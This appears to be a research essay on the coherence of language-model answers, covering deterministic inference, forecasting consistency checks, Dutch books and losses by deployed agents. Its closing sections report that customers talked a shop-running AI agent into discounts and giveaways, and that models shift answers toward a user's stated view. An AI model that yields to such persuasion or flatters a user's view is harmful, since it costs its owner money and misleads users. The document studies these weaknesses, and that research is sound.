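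Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". These two statements don't conflict, but the same kind of variation can change a probability or a recommendation.

The fix is to group the additions the same way whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version therefore took about 60% longer than the standard software, although Thinking Machines Lab hadn't put much work into making it fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible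 RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, another program for running language models.

Spending computation to ensure that identical requests get identical replies adds very little coherence, because answers to different questions can still disagree. Even two people who type the same question may get different answers if their conversations or documents differ. A firm that only wants identical replies to identical requests could store the first reply and reuse it until new evidence arrives, which is faster than computing it again.

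Repeatability is more valuable to researchers and auditors. A firm that wants to know why two employees received conflicting forecasts can reproduce both replies exactly and then change one detail at a time.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies ran the same model at several effort levels and measured the coherence, accuracy and delay of its answers to linked questions. *Latent Coherence* has the right questions but tested each model at only one effort level and reports no waiting times. Four of its models also ran through batch services, which process requests later at half price.

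A researcher could extend Potash's experiment fairly easily. Potash has released the questions and code, and confirmed that each provider's effort setting changes the number of reasoning tokens. The 1,590 prompts cost only about $4 with GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort. The new experiment would ask the same model every question at each effort level, and with reasoning switched off where possible. It would use several wordings of each question so that noise doesn't hide a change in persistent conflict. It should include judgments as well as calculations, because reasoning is more likely to help with calculations.

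It should also compare longer reasoning with other uses of the same computation. If maximum effort takes ten times as many tokens as low effort, the same number of tokens would cover ten low-effort answers in different wordings, or one prompt containing all the linked questions, with tokens left over. The options would also differ in delay. If more effort made each answer more accurate but left the persistent conflict unchanged, a developer would need one of the other methods to make the answers agree.

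## Whether coherent answers are more accurate

Extra computation for coherence is easier to justify if it also makes the answers more accurate. Coherent forecasters may tend to be accurate, in which case a firm could use coherence to choose between models before anyone knows what will happen. But that wouldn't show that making a forecaster more coherent makes it more accurate, which is the claim needed to justify reconciling a model's answers. A witness who saw an accident usually tells a story without contradictions, but coaching another witness to remove contradictions from their story doesn't tell them what happened.

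Accuracy dominance guarantees only a lower total error across linked questions, and the reduction is often small, so experiments have to measure how much coherence helps in practice.

### Do more coherent models forecast better?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested the first claim on models that are now two years old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. The events happened after the models' training data ended, but the outcomes were known by the time of the study. A model turned these questions into linked sets, and each forecaster answered every question separately.

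The study used ten checks. Three compare a claim with its negation, two wordings of one question, and a claim with something it implies. Four cover claims combined with "and" and "or". Two cover conditional probabilities. For example, if a strike has a 20% chance and a shipment would be late in 80% of strikes, the chance of a strike and a late shipment must be 16%. The last check uses the law of total probability.

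To measure violations, Paleka and colleagues used a relative of the arbitrage profit. The arbitrage profit assumes fixed prices and a limited stake. Here the bettor trades with a logarithmic market maker, an automatic trader that changes its price as people bet. A bettor who moves the probability of an event from p to p′ gains ln p′ − ln p if it happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The score is the largest gain the bettor can guarantee by moving all the linked probabilities. For a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b, it is

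−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation score about 0.01 on the logarithmic measure, which was the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by the same amount, so both pairs have an arbitrage profit of 0.05. But the second pair scores 0.057 on the logarithmic measure, which gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

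The next table shows the correlation between forecasters' coherence violations and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability in two steps | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
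| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

There were at most 15 forecasters, some of them the same model with different instructions, so a correlation of −0.36 could easily be chance. The conditional checks are more convincing because they correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions. They may also be harder to pass without knowing anything. Answering 50% to everything fails them because they require one probability to equal the product of others, and 50% of 50% is 25%.

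General ability explains part of the pattern, because better models tend to be both more coherent and better informed. Error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the correlations for all ten checks combined. General ability may also explain the correlation of 0.91 that Andrews and Sarkar found across fifteen newer models. Coherence can still help a firm choose a model, but these comparisons can't show what would happen if a developer made one model more coherent.

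### Enforcing the checks

Paleka and colleagues tested that second claim with a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which works in three steps:

1. It takes the user's question and generates questions linked to it, such as its negation.
2. It puts each question to the model separately.
3. It finds the nearest consistent set of probabilities by the logarithmic measure, and returns the one for the user's question.

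For the shipment forecasts of 70% and 45%, it would return 62.8%, close to the 62.5% from a solver that moves both equally.

One pass of the program doesn't guarantee consistency, even on the check it enforces. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording, and 70% to a rewording of that. The program corrects the first answer against the second and returns about 55%. Asked the second question, it corrects that answer against the third and returns about 65%, so the two corrected answers still differ by about 10 points. Running the program on its own corrected answers narrows the gap, but each further round multiplies the number of queries.

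The experiments used GPT-4o mini on the news questions, with up to four rounds. Without correction, the model's Brier score was 0.185 and its average violation over the ten checks was 0.030.

| Check enforced | Violation of that check, before and after four rounds | Average violation of all ten after four rounds | Brier score after one round | Brier score after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
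| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

Each version made the forecasts more coherent on the check it enforced. Enforcing negation, however, made them less accurate and less coherent overall. The other two versions improved accuracy a little, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain across their experiments. When they enforced negation and rewording together, the Brier score (higher is worse) rose to 0.202 after four rounds.

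A correction can reduce accuracy if the answer to the linked question is worse than the original answer. Correcting for negation amounts to averaging the direct forecast with the forecast implied by the negated question. The Brier score of an ordinary average is never worse than the mean of the two forecasts' scores. So if the program had used ordinary averages, the corrected forecasts' score of 0.204 would mean that the implied forecasts scored 0.223 or worse. The program averages log-odds instead, so this figure is approximate, but GPT-4o mini was probably much worse at the negated questions.

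Making two answers agree can also make one of them conflict with a third. Suppose a model gives A 40%, B 30% and "A and B" 25%, which is coherent. Asked about the negation of "A and B", it mistakenly gives 45%, which implies 55% for "A and B". The program then raises "A and B" to 39%, more than the probability of B alone. In the experiment, violations of the "A and B" check rose from 0.006 to 0.035 as the program enforced negation more strictly.

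Enforcing all ten checks at once might avoid this problem, but it would take 49 queries per question for one round, or 49⁴ (about 5.8 million) for four. Paleka and colleagues estimated that with GPT-4o mini this would cost about $0.02 per question for one round and $2,500 for four, so they didn't run it.

### Averaging, searching and stretching

The small gain from enforcing agreement between rewordings may have come simply from averaging two forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of averaging directly. In its system, ten agents separately search the news and forecast the same event, and a supervisor agent reconciles their forecasts. The system doesn't check whether answers to linked questions agree.

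| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor reads ten forecasts and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor also searches for evidence | 0.1125 |

The supervisor that only read the forecasts did worse than a simple mean because it gave too much weight to outliers. The better supervisor identified what the agents disagreed about, such as how often similar events had happened, and searched for the answer. Its forecast replaced the mean only when the supervisor was highly confident that its forecast was better. This fits the advice that Joshua, whose probabilities for a coin conflicted, should go back to the evidence. But the supervisor improved on the mean by only 0.0015, about a third of the gain from averaging.

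A step that took less computation improved accuracy more. The models' forecasts were too close to 50%, so Alur and colleagues made them more extreme by multiplying their log-odds by √3. Applying this to the mean of ten forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 without any further queries.

That step can make coherent answers incoherent. If a model gives three mutually exclusive outcomes a probability of one third each, the formula lowers each to 23%, so they add up to 69% instead of 100%. Alur and colleagues scored each question separately, so their test would not show this problem. The problem is a practical case of Thorstad's trade-off, since a developer who wanted both benefits would have to reconcile the answers again.

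### Coherence by arithmetic

Asking linked questions in one prompt, which made GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts almost fully coherent, gets agreement with much less computation. *Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) tested this method on legal deadlines and also checked whether the answers were right. It used British employment judgments in which the tribunal had to decide whether someone had filed a claim in time. For each case, a model gave the filing date, the deadline, the last day on which the claim would have been in time, the number of days late, a verdict, and whether the claim met the deadline. The filing date minus the deadline, for example, must equal the number of days late.

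GPT-5.4 contradicted itself in four of seven cases when it answered the six questions separately. It never did when it answered them in one prompt, but its correct verdicts fell from five to four. Gemma, a small open model, also stopped contradicting itself, but its correct verdicts fell from four of six to two of seven.

The study covers only seven cases, drawn from six judgments. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by one verdict, which is no evidence that coherence does harm. The improvement in coherence is also uncertain. Four cases changed, all for the better, but if each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have changed in the same direction one time in eight. The study does show that a model can remove every contradiction without getting more verdicts right.

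Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, explain how this can happen with probabilities. If asked separately about each year, a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and 60% confident that he was born in 1990. Just mentioning a claim seems to make the model more likely to accept it. If the model sees both years together, it can make its numbers add up "via simple arithmetic", without knowing any more about when he was born. The user then can't see the mismatch, which was a sign that the model was guessing.

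Their method uses that sign. The model answers a question, generates alternative answers and rates its confidence in each answer separately. If the ratings add up to more than 100%, the method adjusts for overlapping alternatives and divides each rating by the total. The two birth years would each get 50%. When Qwen3-8B answered trivia questions, the total was higher on average for wrong answers.

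In one comparison, two models rated the same candidate answers either together or separately with rescaling. The Brier score here measures how well a model's confidence matched whether its answer was right. Separate ratings improved the score from 0.337 to 0.270 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.511 to 0.262 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This is some of the best evidence for the second claim, but rescaling can only lower confidence, which tends to help overconfident models like these. GPT-4.1 became slightly worse at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, so its gain came from being less confident in general. Qwen3-8B, tested with next-word probabilities instead of written ones, improved its Brier score from 0.242 to 0.190, and the chance that it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one rose from 82% to 85%. Lowering every confidence by the same proportion couldn't have raised that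 chance, so the conflicts between its ratings must have contained useful information.

A developer could therefore ask linked questions in separate prompts to find out where the model is guessing, and ask them in one prompt when the user only needs the figures to be consistent. Testing coherence in one prompt would be a poor way to choose between models, because a model could pass just by doing the arithmetic correctly.

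### Evidence from people

Research on people also supports the first claim better than the second, though not all of it supports either. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, surveyed economists about a screening test for prostate cancer. Economists whose beliefs about the test's reliability were consistent with Bayes' rule were, if anything, less accurate than the others in estimating the risk of the disease. An economist can apply Bayes' rule correctly but start with the wrong idea of how common the cancer is.

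Earlier studies had also found no consistent link, but Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that these were too small. Those studies also used mismatched measures, so opposite errors could cancel out in the coherence score but not in the accuracy score. More recent studies did find a link, including one in which the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament also did better on tests of coherence. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) have since developed a questionnaire that uses coherence to look for good forecasters, described in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*.

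Coherence can also help to combine forecasts. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd and colleagues developed a way to combine forecasts from experts who contradict themselves or skip questions. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues asked people extra linked questions, adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to the more coherent people. They reported that this improved on a simple average by up to 30%. That figure doesn't separate the two claims, because adjusting answers changes each person's probabilities, while weighting changes only how much each person's forecast counts.

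Collins and colleagues separated the two effects by reanalysing Karvetski's data. They corrected everyone's answers first, then measured how much weighting added. The 58 students had judged statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether either was. Giving nearly all the weight to whoever was most coherent on each topic worked best, reducing the average error by a further 21.4%.

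Weighting by coherence helped more when a student saw the linked statements about 60 questions apart than when they came one after another. Correct answers are always coherent, so students who knew about the moon landing stayed coherent even after forgetting their earlier replies. When the statements came together, students who knew nothing could still make their numbers fit. A language model questioned in separate sessions is in a similar position to the students who saw the statements far apart, which may be why we can learn something about what it knows from conflicts between its answers.

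Coherence on other topics predicted a student's accuracy much less well. For an assistant, this suggests checking for conflicts among answers related to the question instead of giving each model one overall coherence score. Potash's finding that larger residuals went with larger errors also supports this.

In a second set of experiments, 2,858 people received some probabilities about two species of turtle and had to work out others. Following Bayes' rule made an answer correct, so coherence and accuracy depended on the same skill. Collins and colleagues call this the causal route to accuracy, and distinguish it from the diagnostic route, where coherence is only a sign that someone knows the facts. The causal route matters most for an assistant that already has the relevant numbers and must combine them.

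### Consistency where nobody has an answer key

Some questions can't be settled by waiting for an outcome. For example, philosophers disagree about whether insects are conscious, so a developer can't reward a model for the right answer. But most philosophers would agree that the model should give the same answer to two wordings of the question. Oesterheld, who also worked on the theory of bounded inductive rationality, ran a small preliminary test of whether this kind of consistency is a sign of competence.

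The models rated critiques from a dataset on philosophical and other conceptual questions. The dataset can also be used to score how often a model ranks two critiques in the wrong order. Oesterheld made 398 slightly reworded critiques and compared each model's average ratings for the original and the rewording, over 20 to 40 samples of each. Oesterheld then divided the difference by how much the model's ratings vary across the dataset, because a model that gave everything nearly the same rating would otherwise look very consistent.

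Across 32 models, inconsistency and ranking errors had a correlation of 0.38 with one extremely inconsistent model excluded, and 0.19 with it included. General ability could again explain much of this, so Oesterheld also tested 116 combinations of prompt and randomness setting on a single model, GPT-5 Nano, and found a correlation of 0.24. A similar test on an older model, Claude Haiku 3, found almost no correlation (0.03), but Anthropic retired the model before the test was complete.

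The GPT-5 Nano test most resembles the choice a developer faces, because it holds the model fixed. If both measures follow a bell curve, the most consistent of the 116 settings would have about a two-in-three chance of ranking critiques better than a setting picked at random. That gain is modest, and testing each setting takes thousands of samples, but the method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. More samples might reveal a stronger link, since the margins of error for nearly all the settings overlapped. Training a model to be consistent would optimize the measure much more strongly than choosing among existing prompts, and the model might learn to score well without judging any better. For example, giving more ratings of exactly 0 or 1 would increase the variation that the measure divides by, which could make the model look more consistent.

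## What inconsistent answers let users and adversaries do

Conflicting answers alone cost an assistant's owner nothing. An outsider can make a sure profit from them only by acting on both answers, and only if the owner has to honour both. Suppose the assistant that gave 70% for arrival by Friday and 45% for missing it also traded tickets at those prices, each paying $1 if its event happens. A customer could sell it one of each for $1.15, later pay out $1 on the winning ticket, and keep $0.15. The customer couldn't make this profit if the assistant only gave advice.

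A customer can gain from inconsistent answers even when the assistant's owner has to honour only one of them. Suppose a shop's AI assistant quotes $90 in one session and $110 in another for an item that costs the shop $100. If the shop must honour whichever quote the customer prefers, people who ask twice will pay $90, and the shop will lose $10 on each of those sales. The customer isn't guaranteed a profit, because they still have to want the item.

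| Situation | Can one person act on both answers? | Must the owner honour both? |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees get conflicting forecasts | Usually not | No, but the firm itself acts on both |
| An agent trades at its stated probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot contradicts its company's policy page | Yes | Perhaps the one the customer relied on |
| A shop agent lowers a price it has already quoted | Yes | Only the lower one |
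| A user asks again until a forecast suits | Yes | No |

Of these, only the trading agent is open to a Dutch book.

### Bets and trades

Filbry and colleagues built Dutch books from forecasts that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate chats at a low reasoning setting. The model put the chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 at 35%, and the chance that China wouldn't at 88%. A bettor who sold it a $1 ticket on each outcome would collect $1.23 and pay out $1. The model also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75%. A bettor who bought a $1 ticket on the first forecast from the model and sold it one on the second would earn 20 cents whatever happened, and another dollar if the share was at least 70% but below 75%.

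*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) already reported that ChatGPT failed to recognise when differently worded sentences meant the same thing, which left it open to Dutch books. The paper also explains how a model could give too little probability to a sentence that is always true. Suppose the model divides its probability among sentences as pieces of text, and its language has only four sentences. If "p" and an unrelated "q" get a quarter each and "not p" gets nothing, only a half remains for "p or not p", which is always true. The model should then accept a bet against "p or not p" if the reward is large enough.

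Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed in *Dutch books and money pumps* that language models are also open to money pumps. Their repair adjusts the model's outputs after they are produced, without retraining the model. A repair of this kind could, for example, move the Taiwan forecasts to 23.5% and 76.5%. But it needs both answers, so if they went to two customers a week apart, the owner would need a record of the first.

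Models also show the preference reversals that psychologists found in people, choosing one gamble but putting a higher price on the other. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a preregistered study posted on the forum LessWrong, compared models at different reasoning settings. Every model was less inconsistent at the highest setting, but substantial inconsistency remained, so an assistant may still be exploitable even if its owner pays for maximum effort. Anthropic's models improved most and OpenAI's least. A provider's setting may change several things at once, so longer reasoning may not be the only cause of the improvement.

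A trader can also exploit the way an agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent prices a $1 ticket at 60 cents today. Tomorrow it will read a progress report, which it considers equally likely to be good or bad, and it will then price the ticket at 70 or 30 cents. It should therefore expect tomorrow's price to be 50 cents on average, which conflicts with today's price. A bookmaker can make three trades, each at a price the agent considers fair:

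1. Today, sell the agent a ticket for 60 cents.
2. Also today, pay the agent 50 cents for a promise to pay tomorrow's ticket price, whatever that turns out to be.
3. Tomorrow, buy an identical ticket from the agent at the new price.

The agent receives tomorrow's price for the ticket it sells and pays the same amount to keep its promise. The payouts on the two tickets also cancel, so the agent loses 10 cents whatever the report contains.

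Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculated the most that such trades can take. They assume that the agent must always have enough money to cover the largest possible payments on everything it has sold, without counting what it might receive. The largest sure loss is then

D / (1 + D)

of its initial wealth. D is the largest gap, over all events, between the agent's current probability and the average probability it should expect to give later. In the example, D is 0.1. If the agent starts with $1 and the tickets pay α dollars, it has 1 − 0.1α dollars left after the first two trades and may come to owe α. So α can be at most 1/1.1, or about 91 cents, and the sure loss is a tenth of that, or 9.1% of the agent's wealth. No other set of trades at the agent's prices guarantees more.

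The bound covers only one revision. If the agent repeated the same mistake with its remaining money each time, it would lose more than half of its original money in eight rounds.

Nobody has measured D for a trading assistant, but there is evidence that language models revise their probabilities badly. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models some of a patient's measurements and obtained a probability of diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and obtained another. They compared the second probability with the one implied by Bayes' rule and the model's other answers. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and larger for the rest. These gaps can't be used directly as values of D, because D compares averages over all the evidence that might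 turn up, and errors in opposite directions would cancel. Six of the seven models also forecast less accurately after seeing the remaining measurements.

### Do stated probabilities guide action?

Someone can exploit a model's stated probabilities only if the model trades at them. The model will do so if software turns its probabilities directly into orders, but it may not if it places its own bets.

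Pal and colleagues asked their models for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probability and told them to bet. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 60% should bet on the event. Each model bet in line with its own forecast at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more than half the time.

Most of the models bet correctly on artificial cases such as a fair coin, so they could do the task. Deference to the market doesn't explain bets in the wrong direction either. The prompt described the market as fair, which might have led a model to move its estimate towards the market's. But a model that moved partway from 70% towards 60% would still have reason to bet on the event, and one that moved all the way would have no reason to bet.

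Each model usually bet on the same side when the researchers changed the goal it was to maximise, so its bets were fairly stable even though they didn't follow from its forecasts. An adversary would probably learn more from watching such a model bet than from asking it for probabilities.

That study assumed a goal for the models. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test that doesn't need one. They ask a model how likely a patient is to have a condition and, in a separate session, whether it would diagnose the condition or abstain. If the stated probability is the belief the model acts on, then among patients with the same stated probability, those who have the condition should be no more likely to get the diagnosis than those who don't.

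Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of having a condition, and 40 of them have it. If the model diagnoses 30 of those 40 but only 10 of the other 60, its decisions must draw on information that its stated probability left out. Andrews reports that the study found violations of its requirements, which suggests that the stated probabilities don't fully explain the models' decisions. Meeting those requirements would prove less, because a model that picked its probabilities and diagnoses at random would also meet them.

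These findings mean that it is harder for an adversary to plan a Dutch book from a model's forecasts. They also mean that a firm that pays to reconcile those forecasts may not get better decisions from the model unless software makes the decisions from the corrected forecasts.

Incoherence can change decisions even when nobody trades against the system. Reason and colleagues tested eight kinds of approximate statistical model, none of them an assistant, on choosing which data to collect next. Two formulas for the value of new data always agree when a model is coherent, but with these models they led to different choices in 26 to 80% of decisions. The loss from a different choice depended on the model's accuracy and did not correlate with the researchers' measure of incoherence. They treat incoherence as a sign that something may be wrong, not as proof, which seems right for assistants too.

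### Statements that a firm has to stand by

Many AI assistants speak for a company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said that the customer could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that said the airline did not give these reductions after travel. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said and that the correct policy was on its website. The British Columbia tribunal that heard the case saw no reason why the customer should have trusted one part of the website more than another, and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

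The airline lost money because its chatbot misstated the policy, not because the chatbot's reply conflicted with the policy page it linked to. The customer relied only on the reply, and would have had at least as good a claim if the page had never existed. However, a program that compared the reply with the page could have caught the error before the customer saw it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a wider range of mistakes. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. After an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the model announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

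Inconsistency caused some of these losses. When the agent lowered a price after quoting it, the customer could choose between two prices, and the shop honoured the lower one. Other losses would have occurred even if every answer had agreed. The agent priced metal cubes below their cost because it hadn't looked the cost up, and it passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that sell online for $15. Later in 2025, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a similar agent into giving away most of its stock, and it lost hundreds of dollars. Giving stock away doesn't necessarily mean the agent was inconsistent, since it could charge every customer nothing.

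These customers gained by persuading the agent to accept worse terms. None of them used a money pump, which is harder because it requires buying something from the agent and selling it back at a higher price.

### Asking again until the answer suits

When an assistant's answers are inconsistent, asking repeatedly can work as well as persuading it. Suppose an assistant that handles refunds approves a borderline request one time in five, at random. A customer who asks once has a 20% chance of approval, while one who asks ten times in fresh sessions has an 89% chance of being approved at least once. If the firm honors any approval, customers who keep asking will get refunds much more often than those who don't.

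A user who repeatedly asks for the same advice may end up worse off. The buyer, for example, should pay for the backup supplier whenever the chance of arrival by Friday is below 66.7%. Suppose the evidence supports a 62% chance, and the assistant's answers vary around that figure with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A buyer who dislikes the expense may keep asking until a forecast is above 66.7%. If the answers follow a bell curve, about one in six will be that high, and ten attempts have an 85% chance of producing at least one such forecast.

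The buyer could have averaged the same ten answers to get a better forecast. The harm comes from keeping the answer that suits the buyer and ignoring the others. An assistant that always gives the same answer to the same wording removes this temptation, although a user can still reword the question.

Other answers change because of what the user says. Even an irrelevant remark can shift a forecast. To test the effect of open disagreement, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were incorrect and recorded whether the models changed them. They then scored how closely a model's confidence in an answer tracked its likelihood of keeping it. A score of 1 means that a model always became more likely to keep its answer as its confidence rose, and −1 means the reverse.

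GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Gemini scored −0.17, so it tended to give way more on answers it was more confident in. Telling models to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about others generally helped, and raised one of Llama's average scores from 0.59 to 0.75. The score doesn't measure how often a model gives way, so a model could score well and still give way to most complaints.

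If a user states a view first, the assistant may shift its answer towards that view, and the user may mistake the answer for independent support. Suppose the buyer thinks arrival by Friday is 75% likely, and the assistant would have said 55% if asked neutrally. Averaging the two gives 65%, so the buyer should pay for the backup. If the assistant instead moves halfway towards the buyer's view and says 65%, the average is 70%, and the buyer declines the backup because the buyer's opinion has been counted twice.

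Safety rules that a model applies unevenly to different wordings of the same request are a related weakness.

### A margin that rules out Dutch books

An agent that trades has a cheap defence, which follows from the distance form of the arbitrage profit. Let p₁, …, pₙ be its stated probabilities and ε their arbitrage profit. Some coherent set of probabilities π₁, …, πₙ then lies within ε of them on every event. Suppose the agent buys a $1 ticket on event i only at pᵢ − s or less, and sells one only at pᵢ + s or more. If the margin s is at least ε, then

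pᵢ − s ≤ πᵢ ≤ pᵢ + s for every event i.

The agent never pays more for a ticket than its expected value under π and never sells one for less, so its trades together have an expected gain of at least zero under π. If they lost money in every outcome, their expected gain would be negative, so no Dutch book can exist, even if the agent doesn't know what π is.

A smaller margin isn't enough. At the stated probabilities, the bettor's best stakes guarantee a profit of ε per unit staked. The margin costs the bettor s per unit, which leaves a guaranteed profit of ε − s whenever s is smaller than ε. For the shipment forecasts, ε is 0.075:

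| Margin | Agent buys "arrives by Friday" at | Agent buys "misses Friday" at | Sure profit from selling it one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70¢ | 45¢ | 15¢ |
| 5¢ | 65¢ | 40¢ | 5¢ |
| 7.5¢ | 62.5¢ | 37.5¢ | 0 |

Adding the margin takes almost no computation when a customer asks for a price, but it may drive customers away. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's stock tests, a margin of a fifth of a cent would match the average arbitrage profit and deter almost no one. Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, would need a margin of about 20 cents. At that margin, an agent that assigned an event a 60% probability would buy at about 40 cents and sell at about 80, and few people would trade with it.

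A margin equal to the average profit is also too small, because a bettor will look for the worst cases. The profit available against GPT-OSS-120B was several times the average in some cases, and a customer who can write part of the prompt can raise it further with irrelevant remarks. The margin must also cover chance variation. If the agent prices the same ticket at 66 cents in one session and 58 in another on the same evidence, a customer can profit by selling at the first price and buying at the second unless the margin is at least four cents on each trade. The owner can keep the margin small by offering few events, fixing the wording of each question, and keeping customers' text out of the forecasting prompt.

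The margin also doesn't protect against plain error. A customer who has phoned the carrier and knows the shipment has arrived will pay 77.5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar.

### Stake limits, written policies and memory

A limit on stakes is cruder, but it also caps losses from bad forecasts and persuasion. If the arbitrage profit is 0.075 per dollar staked and the agent accepts total stakes of $1,000, it can lose at most $75 to a Dutch book. The limit has to apply across all customers combined, since one person may open several accounts, and the agent will have to refuse some large honest trades.

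Unlike a margin or a stake limit, a written policy can settle what an assistant should tell someone about a refund, provided something makes the assistant follow it. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's written policy. The shop agent's plan to end discounts failed because the agent could still grant them. A program that rejected any discount outside the policy would have prevented this, but it would also have refused some exceptions that a sensible manager would allow. It would enforce a bad policy, such as selling metal cubes below cost, just as reliably.

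Keeping a record of the agent's open trades leaves it more freedom. Before each new trade, a program could add up the agent's gains and losses across all its trades, including the new one, for each possible outcome, and block the trade if every outcome gave a loss. If the agent had bought a ticket on arrival by Friday for 70 cents, the program would stop it from buying one on missing Friday for 45. This is far less work than reconciling all of the agent's answers, because it covers only the agent's trades. But every session has to share the record, and the program has to recognise when two differently worded tickets concern the same shipment.

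To prevent money pumps, the record also has to include what the agent has given up, as Thornley's policy requires. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects such policies as an account of rationality, but a firm only wants the agent to stop losing money, and a program can block the trade whether or not the policy is rational.

For most trading agents, a stake limit should come first, because it also limits losses from mistakes the owner hasn't foreseen. A margin is worth adding when the events are few and the model is already nearly coherent. With many linked events, the safe margin may be too wide to attract customers, and a shared record of trades becomes more useful.

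### Measuring the losses of deployed agents

The Dutch book profits reported for language models come from hypothetical bets. The finding that incoherence seldom harms people much is also weakly supported, because few researchers looked for the harm. Data on losses from agents in real use would be much better evidence.

A firm that runs a trading agent could collect each customer's trades, grouping accounts that appear to belong to the same person. It could then calculate the customer's profit in the worst outcome, using only what was known when the trades took place. Any profit above zero is a guaranteed gain from incoherence. The rest of the agent's losses come from bad forecasts, persuasion or bad luck. For quotes and refunds, the firm could repeat each request in fresh sessions and compare the terms the firm honoured with those the agent usually offers.

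The firm should also pay testers to attack the agent with small amounts of real money, because if it has seen no losses, that may only mean nobody has tried. If the testers make most of their money by talking the agent into bad prices, the firm should use its computation to check costs and policies. If they make most of it by exploiting inconsistencies between the agent's answers, and a margin wide enough to stop them would drive away customers, the firm has good reason to use computation to reconcile answers before the agent commits to them.
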